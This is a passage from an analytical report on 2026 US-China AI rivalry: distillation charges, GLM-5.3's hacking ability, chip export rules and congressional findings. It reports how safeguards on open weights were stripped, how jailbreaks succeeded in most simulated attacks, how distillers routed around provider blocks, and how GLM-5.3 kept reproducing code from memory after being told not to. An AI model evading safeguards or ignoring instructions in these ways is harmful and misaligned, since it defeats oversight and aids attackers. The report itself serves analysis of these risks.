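The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Moonshot had about two weeks to collect outputs between Fable's return on 1 July and the announcement of K3, plus the short time Fable had been on sale before the June shutdown. Moonshot had almost certainly done most of the basic training of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model by then. It could still have used Fable's answers in the final stages of training, where distilled examples help most. Claude models that Moonshot had allegedly copied earlier could have contributed at any stage.

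Even if the charge is true, there is no sign that K3 acquired Fable's hacking ability. The leading American models ran arbitrary code on about half of the ExploitBench tasks, while K3 did so on none. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. One possible reason is that Anthropic designed the public version of Fable to refuse dangerous requests, so anything Moonshot collected from it would contain few examples of successful hacking.

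The day after the White House memorandum, Lebovic (2026) argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that distilled models no longer always fall short of the originals. His example was the hacking abilities of GLM-5.1, an earlier Zhipu model. If he was right, the Chinese developers were adding something of their own, because a student model that only imitated its teacher would be unlikely to beat it.

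Fedasiuk similarly argued that many people in Washington exaggerated the importance of distillation. He attributed DeepSeek's R1 breakthrough mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. He also described Moonshot's work on "swarms" of cooperating AI agents as homegrown. He thought that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Fedasiuk supports sanctions on laboratories that commit fraud on an industrial scale, so he had no obvious reason to play down what they gained from it.

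### GLM-5.3

Zhipu soon came much closer to the American models. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime it gave access to selected partners, much as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen for Reuters, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

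Zhipu published its own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and verify flaws in source code, KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5. In a six-hour version of ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

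A company's scores for its own product deserve some suspicion, but Zhipu was admitting that it was well behind in building exploits. Zhipu's figure for Mythos 5 is also close to the 76 per cent average that British and American officials had reported for the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found a similar improvement, concluding on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

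CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Twelve days later Anthropic made the comparison that most alarmed Congress. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of people outside Anthropic's control. Their evidence came from several kinds of test, which Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes:

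- On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.
- On an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed all of them.
- Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.
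- GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40.

The ExploitBench results are too close to tell the two models apart. They differ by 1.5 percentage points, and with this many attempts, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four or five points. Anthropic counted successful attempts rather than flaws, which is probably why its 14 per cent for Mythos Preview looks so much lower than the 21 of 41 flaws it reported in May.

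The internal benchmark provides less evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 6 per cent of its tasks and Kimi K3 on none. GLM-5.3's four successes in 100 are hard to distinguish from Mythos Preview's six, and not very easy to distinguish from none. If GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 were equally good, chance would produce a difference as large as four successes to none about one time in eight. The browser exploit is better evidence that GLM-5.3 could do something new, although skilled people were helping and one success doesn't show how often it would work.

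If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, the lag was 129 days, or 4.2 months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to Zhipu's announcement of GLM-5.3. Measured to the release of the weights in late August, it was about 4.7 months. Anthropic had forecast on 2 June that other companies would take 6 to 12 months, but by its own later assessment Zhipu took about ten weeks from that date.

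But Mythos Preview was no longer the best American model. Zhipu's own ExploitBench figures put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5, so China had matched the American frontier of April but not that of August. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee wrote in their November report that the assumption that Chinese models were safely six months behind "no longer holds in critical areas", especially hacking. CAISI's estimate and the comparison with Mythos Preview both support this, but only for exploit-building.

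The gap was wider on longer attacks. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios that each required several linked steps, such as getting into a protected service and then moving to other machines. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of twelve out of twelve. The tests differed, so the results can't be converted into a lag in months, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 was better at building a single exploit than at running a whole operation.

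Irregular also gave a reason to distrust some of the bug-finding scores. In its tests on open-source code, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. The rules allowed this, but the model may have remembered some flaws rather than discovered them. In another test, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers told it not to. A model that relies on memory could match Mythos 5 on published flaws and still do worse on new software. American models may have the same weakness, so the fairest comparison would use flaws that none of the models could have seen in training.

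Anthropic had several interests in the result. It sells access to closed models that compete with free ones, and it was considering a stock market listing while calling for regulation. Evidence that a Chinese open-weight model was dangerous would make Anthropic's own approach look safer and would support both its decision to withhold Mythos Preview and its long-standing case for chip controls. Anthropic chose and ran the tests, and outsiders can't repeat the ones that use its internal benchmark.

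These interests are a reason to look for other evidence, and there is a fair amount. CAISI, Zhipu, Irregular and Japan's institute all found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model. Only the claim that it equalled Mythos Preview rests mainly on Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders. Admitting that a free model had caught up with Mythos Preview was poor advertising for Anthropic, which charged for access to Mythos Preview.

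### Public weights and their safeguards

Anthropic was more worried about who could use GLM-5.3 than about its exact score. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can close an account, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. Zhipu gave up those powers when it published the weights. It could take down its own copy, but people who had already downloaded the files could keep using and sharing them. Zhipu also could not make anyone install a safer version if somebody found a fault in the first. UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

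Publishing the weights also weakens the safeguards. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run the weights on their own machines need not use those systems. Zhipu had also trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks. That training is part of the downloaded weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them. Because the model still has the knowledge needed for hacking after it learns to refuse, someone can weaken the refusals without destroying the ability.

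Tom's Hardware reports that after Anthropic's researchers altered the company's own copies of the models, GLM-5.3 refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests and GLM-5.3-Flash 14 per cent. Kumari adds that GLM-5.3 could still do most of its normal work. Even on the unaltered model, simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated attacks. The techniques didn't work on Claude in the same tests, but Claude is Anthropic's own product, and the company has more experience defending it than anyone.

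CAISI thought that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. A high refusal rate in a test of the official version is therefore some evidence that the safeguards work against careless or casual users, but very little evidence that they would stop a determined attacker.

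Misuse has practical limits. Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, which would put the full model beyond many amateurs. But a criminal group could rent the hardware, and a state would already have it. The smaller Flash model needs less computing power and built its exploit for about $20 at Zhipu's prices. That exploit used known flaws, so anyone who had installed the patches would have been safe.

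Zhipu's two-week delay gave defenders a little time. The company said it had recorded 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and its partners could start looking for more before everyone else had the weights. But even if defenders fixed 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, which is optimistic, they would fix only about a tenth in two weeks. Zhipu also planned to reserve the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek, but it could enforce this only on its own service.

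*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Permanent limits give a developer more control but leave defenders dependent on a company and its government. UK AISI says the benefits of open-weight models include that users can run them privately and that no provider can change or withdraw them. Fable's 18-day shutdown in June gave foreign security teams good reason to value those benefits, even in a model whose safeguards they did not trust.

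## Chip sales and rented computing power, December 2025 to December 2026

China's leading AI laboratories still relied on Nvidia's chips to build their best models in 2026, according to *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The laboratories could buy the chips, smuggle them or rent them in other countries. The Trump administration made buying easier in January 2026 and renting much harder in November.

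### Why a copy still needs chips

A laboratory that knows exactly how a rival trained a model still needs computing power to train its own, usually most of it for pre-training. Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, helps mainly later, in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expected measures against distillation to slow updates to existing models first. Losing rented chips would do more damage to the pre-training of new flagship models.

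A shortage also limits what a company can do with a finished model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released K3 in July. In mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, reportedly to free chips for training. Engineers at both companies and at Alibaba told the Journal that shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year.

The export rules did not cover renting because they applied to moving a chip, and a rented chip stays where it is. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud services also put rented computing capacity outside the EAR. Chinese companies were renting chips soon after the first chip controls. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a report that iFlytek, which could not buy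 Nvidia's A100 chips, was renting them instead. For training a model, the main disadvantage of renting is that the owner can cut the customer off.

### The H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but it was the most advanced one the company could legally ship to China. BIS put the change into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its default had been to refuse licences for such chips, but it would now consider each application on its merits.

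Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for these sales. They could not reduce the supply to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, so the cap would rise with American sales. Buyers had to follow screening procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

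Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors.

Critics thought China lacked chips more than anything else and that the sales supplied them. "We are arming China by selling these chips," Representative Michael McCaul said (Radar Online, *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales*, 2026). *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China could exploit.

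Chinese companies received far fewer chips than the US government approved. The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. But deliveries of Nvidia's H200s were still negligible in mid-July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first ones in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

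The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the government would not approve large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

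On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### The rule of 19 November

A day earlier, BIS had released a rule on rented chips. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule took effect on 19 November, although the public could comment until January.

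It came out days after Huang resigned over reports about his private life, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed had built data centres in Southeast Asia and, according to the Journal's unnamed sources, arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to reach China. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November.

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within or between foreign countries, if the sender knows that they will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), which BIS calculates from the speed of the chips. It doesn't declare renting to be an export. The rule covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever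 the data centre is.

BIS anticipated several ways round this:

- **Splitting the chips between sites.** Data centres count as one if a network lets them share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these "linked data centers".
- **Changing customers later.** An operator that starts providing this much computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence even if the chips are already installed.
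- **Using a middleman.** According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when a non-Chinese customer rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company or supply models to it.
- **Not asking.** Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. A seller must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, and keep records. If the data centre won't say, the seller has to resolve the matter before shipping anything.

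BIS will consider applications case by case. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt, as long as someone files a report. BIS said in guidance on 1 December that data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

BIS also claimed that an older rule had always covered some of these arrangements, such as a data centre whose chips were used mainly by a Chinese company. It told companies that had broken that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". Operators who had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions now had to ask their lawyers whether existing contracts had been illegal from the start.

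A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. The government thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries. National Law Review (2026) explains that companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the chips, their quantity and everyone involved. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations, but the other law firms' summaries name only the five countries.

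### Model weights after the rule

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. Holland & Knight and National Law Review report that this removed classification 4E091, which covered the weights of large closed models, and the provision that extended it to models trained abroad. BIS kept the corresponding provision for chips made abroad with American technology.

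The government repealed 4E091, the only export rule written specifically for model weights, while it was tightening controls on the chips used to produce models. The rule had never taken effect, so the repeal changed little in practice. BIS could still try to restrict a particular model with an is-informed letter, as it did in June, but the legal doubts about that letter remain.

### What the threshold allows

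TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Assume that an Nvidia H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is then 990 × 16 = 15,840, and the limit works out to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

Reuters gives about 750. Training runs never reach a chip's full speed, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of it. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the cluster could perform

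758 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 70 per cent of what DeepSeek needed to train V3, the base model for R1. The table uses the same assumptions and the same rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token.

| Job | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model of V3's size once on 160 billion distilled tokens | 3.6 × 10^22 | 33 hours |
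| Training V3 from scratch | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| Training an illustrative flagship with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | Nearly 2 years |
| Reaching the Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights | 10^26 | More than 10 years |

Using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, could cut these times by up to half. Even so, a company limited to one such cluster could not train a competitive flagship model in a reasonable time. It could rent several unconnected clusters for experiments or serving customers, but training one model across them would require connecting them over a network, and they would then count as linked.

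The limit does much less to stop distillation. The 160 billion tokens in the first row are a high estimate of everything Anthropic, in its February report, accused three Chinese companies of collecting. The cluster could train on them in a day and a half. Reinforcement learning would take longer because the model has to generate many attempts of its own.

The limit also does little against someone who already has a model's weights. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100s, assuming 80 gigabytes each. A cluster at the limit could hold about 20 copies, or somewhat fewer because running the model also takes memory. That is plenty for a hacking operation with a stolen or open-weight model.

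The limit is also low compared with the sales Washington was willing to allow. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so a Chinese company that received 10,000 H200s would have about 13 times the rental limit and could train V3 in about ten days.

### The first weeks

The rule quickly affected business deals. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Bankers were reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use.

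The evidence of delayed models is weaker. Zhipu, or Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but didn't. One of Reuters' unnamed sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. We can't learn much about the rule from the November delay, since the rule took effect only on the 19th. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

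Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. A source told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, it expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer, and that its next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until around mid-2027. This is a worst-case forecast. Existing providers could continue without a licence until February, BIS might grant some of them licences by then, and Moonshot was looking for chips in Europe.

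If the forecast is right, the delay would matter because, at the rate of improvement UK AISI estimated in February, the leading models would handle hacking tasks 2.4 times as long after an extra six months. Chan also expected the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term.

### Evasion, cost and Chinese chips

The rule depends on foreign data centre operators telling the truth about their customers. Industry insiders told the Journal that Chinese companies were already looking for computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious links to China. The new section does not apply to chips that never leave the United States. A rule about foreign data centres also can't affect China's several large clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips.

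Training a flagship model takes thousands of connected chips, which are much harder to hide than a few servers. The insiders said that big enough clusters would be difficult to find and that the smuggled ones fell far short of demand. BIS has also warned governments that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. Evasion will probably continue on a smaller scale, but that would still be progress because the rule is aimed at large training runs.

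The second objection is the cost to companies outside China. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warned lenders that licensing problems could delay data centres, reduce the centres' revenue and lower the value of the chips used as collateral. The rule also restricts factories that make advanced chips for designers that lack American approval, and Holland & Knight expected this to disrupt Israeli designers immediately.

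The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, the smaller data-centre companies in Southeast Asia will bear more of the cost than Nvidia.

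Huang objected that controls push China to develop its own technology, and argued that it should stay reliant on American technology. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a commission that advises Congress on China, replied that Beijing had already decided to steal the technology, build it or both. The H200 sales support Kuiken's view, since Beijing kept out most of the hundreds of thousands of good chips that Washington offered.

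Rented chips support Huang's argument better, because Chinese companies were using them heavily even though Beijing preferred domestic chips. After the rule, Moonshot planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thought that tighter controls could speed up Chinese chip development but that it would still "take a while".

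Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. That would be a large increase if American officials were right that it could make no more than 200,000 in 2025, but still far below demand. One of China's largest data centres, which Huawei filled with its own chips, had only about 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American one. DeepSeek was reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether such systems could sustain long training runs. Good results from V5 would be the first strong evidence that export controls had become much less effective.

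### The bills in Congress

The November rule controls the chips in a data centre but not remote access itself. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access when it could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version, but the bill had not become law by late November.

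Three other bills had a quicker route, because congressional leaders agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip sales to China. It would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
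- The Chip Security Act would require a way to tell which country an exported chip is in.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Act would give Congress only limited power over individual licences, because to block one, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution within the 30 days, and the president could veto it. The 18-month ban would not need a separate vote for each sale.

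The Senate's defence bill included chip restrictions and the House's did not, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure at this stage. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that this time Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days, and both chambers would then have to pass it.

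## Congress on Chinese models, distillation and stolen weights, September to December 2026

Two House committees had also been looking into American companies that run Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November, the day after the rule on rented chips took effect, Andrew Garbarino's Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar's China committee published a joint report on the subject.

### The committees' evidence

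The investigation began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the chairmen asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what they had told the developers. In July the committees added DoorDash, the food delivery company. Over seven months they collected company documents, written answers and internal test records, held closed-door roundtables and received classified briefings.

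They reached five findings, and the public evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Finding | Main public evidence |
|---|---|
| American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track | Information from three companies; traffic data from one service |
| Companies choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes | The companies' own explanations; price comparisons |
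| Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data | Accusations by federal agencies and American developers |
| Giving models away is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent | Chinese policy documents and writing by researchers at a state academy |
| The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave | Hacking tests by Anthropic and CAISI; little about hidden faults |

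The report also has a classified annex, which outsiders can't check.

Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash had no obvious reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models to a hostile committee, so their evidence is credible, but three companies can't represent the whole economy. The traffic data comes from OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that in August 60 per cent of OpenRouter's American token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around for models, so they may use Chinese ones more than most. But OpenRouter can't count the use of models that companies run on their own computers.

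The fourth finding has support from the Chinese government's statements. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. This shows that the government wants influence and the developers want to be paid. It is less clear whether American companies would become dependent, because they can keep running weights they have already downloaded and switch when a better model appears.

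The report makes 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They include keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them. A Department of Homeland Security order had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes another proposal, a national open-weight initiative that would offer public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training.

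These bans would not stop an ordinary private company like Airbnb from using a Chinese model in customer service. That fits the chairmen's July letter to DoorDash, in which they acknowledged the practical reasons for using Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive and high-risk uses.

### The six-month lead

The report's most alarming statement was that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The chairmen relied on Anthropic's and CAISI's tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag supports their claim for building exploits, but the American lead was probably longer for whole cyber operations.

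In April 2025 the China committee already put the American lead below six months, at about three rather than the often-quoted 18, according to HS Today's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. That estimate was about AI in general, so it doesn't contradict the November one. The two reports together don't show that the gap is steadily closing, because the earlier estimate is the smaller one.

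A six-month lead is modestly better for defenders than a four-month lead. If they fix 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they close 74 per cent in six months and 59 per cent in four. At 3 per cent a month, which is closer to Anthropic's figures for open-source software, they close 17 per cent in six months and 11 per cent in four. At that slower rate, most flaws are still open under either estimate of the lead, and faster patching would help much more than two extra months.

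### The South Korean bank breaches

The chairmen cited South Korea as "an early warning". Starting on 30 September, seven Korean financial firms disclosed thefts of personal data. The two largest breaches affected about 40,000 people at Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 at Shinhan Bank, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. Investigators found the same internet address at all seven firms.

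On 7 October the American security company CrowdStrike published its analysis of the attacker's servers. The attacker had used Artex, a Chinese open-source tool for testing networks by attacking them. Artex relies on outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek for its reasoning, according to the Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek's v4.1-flash, so the chairmen's description of a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model was accurate.

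The attacker used American products too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* says the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data. The published accounts don't make clear how much of the hacking each model did.

CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, citing the Chinese-language prompts and the choice of Artex. It did not link the attacks to any known group. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, warned in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* against blaming China because of the tool, which anyone in the world can download. The prompts are better evidence than the tool, but neither suggests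 that the Chinese state was involved.

Lim also thought people without AI would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. That is the strongest part of the chairmen's case, because it suggests cheap models already let one person attack many organisations at once. The methods seem to have been fairly ordinary, though. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the attacker avoided the banks' core networks and tried systems for employees, contractors and loan agents, probably using passwords stolen elsewhere. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank blocked the attempts against them.

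Korean regulators blamed weak authentication and said the firms kept too much data and gave too many people access to it. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*, Shinhan took more than 15 hours to notice its breach and KB Kookmin Bank nearly 68. None of these accounts describes anything like the browser exploits that Mythos Preview or GLM-5.3 built in tests. The case is therefore poor evidence about how close China is to the frontier, though it is good evidence about AI and careless security.

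It also gives little support to the committees' main recommendation. A ban on Chinese models in American government systems limits what defenders run, but the Korean attacker ran the models on his or her own account, which no American procurement rule would have prevented. The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Artex's developer stopped updating it after the attacks. People who already had the code could still use it.

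### The September advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The committees could draw on the agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), to support the charge that Chinese developers had extracted American models' abilities.

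The agencies described an organised supply chain in which the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and sent requests through proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one path, the companies' software switched to another. The software also checked the quality of the answers, in case the provider was deliberately giving worse ones.

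The advisory goes further than the White House's April memorandum by naming which companies copied which models. It states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which supports the charge Michael Kratsios made in July. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The timing is consistent with Zhipu having used that data for GLM-5.3, which it announced in August.

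Some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to the two DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published as an open-weight model. These problems don't refute the main charge, but they suggest that the lists need checking before the government bases sanctions on them.

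The lists also include little about hacking. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba wanted abilities that include legal work, creative writing, mathematics and customer service. Software engineering is the listed ability closest to exploit-building, and a model that is good at one has some of the skills for the other. But the advisory is much stronger evidence of commercial copying than of an attempt to reproduce Mythos.

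The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies gave no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated them. Alleging awareness is much weaker than alleging state sponsorship, and awareness would be unsurprising after American companies had made the charge publicly.

### Proposed answers to distillation

The advisory imposed no penalty and created no new duty. By December the government and the companies had four main ways to respond.

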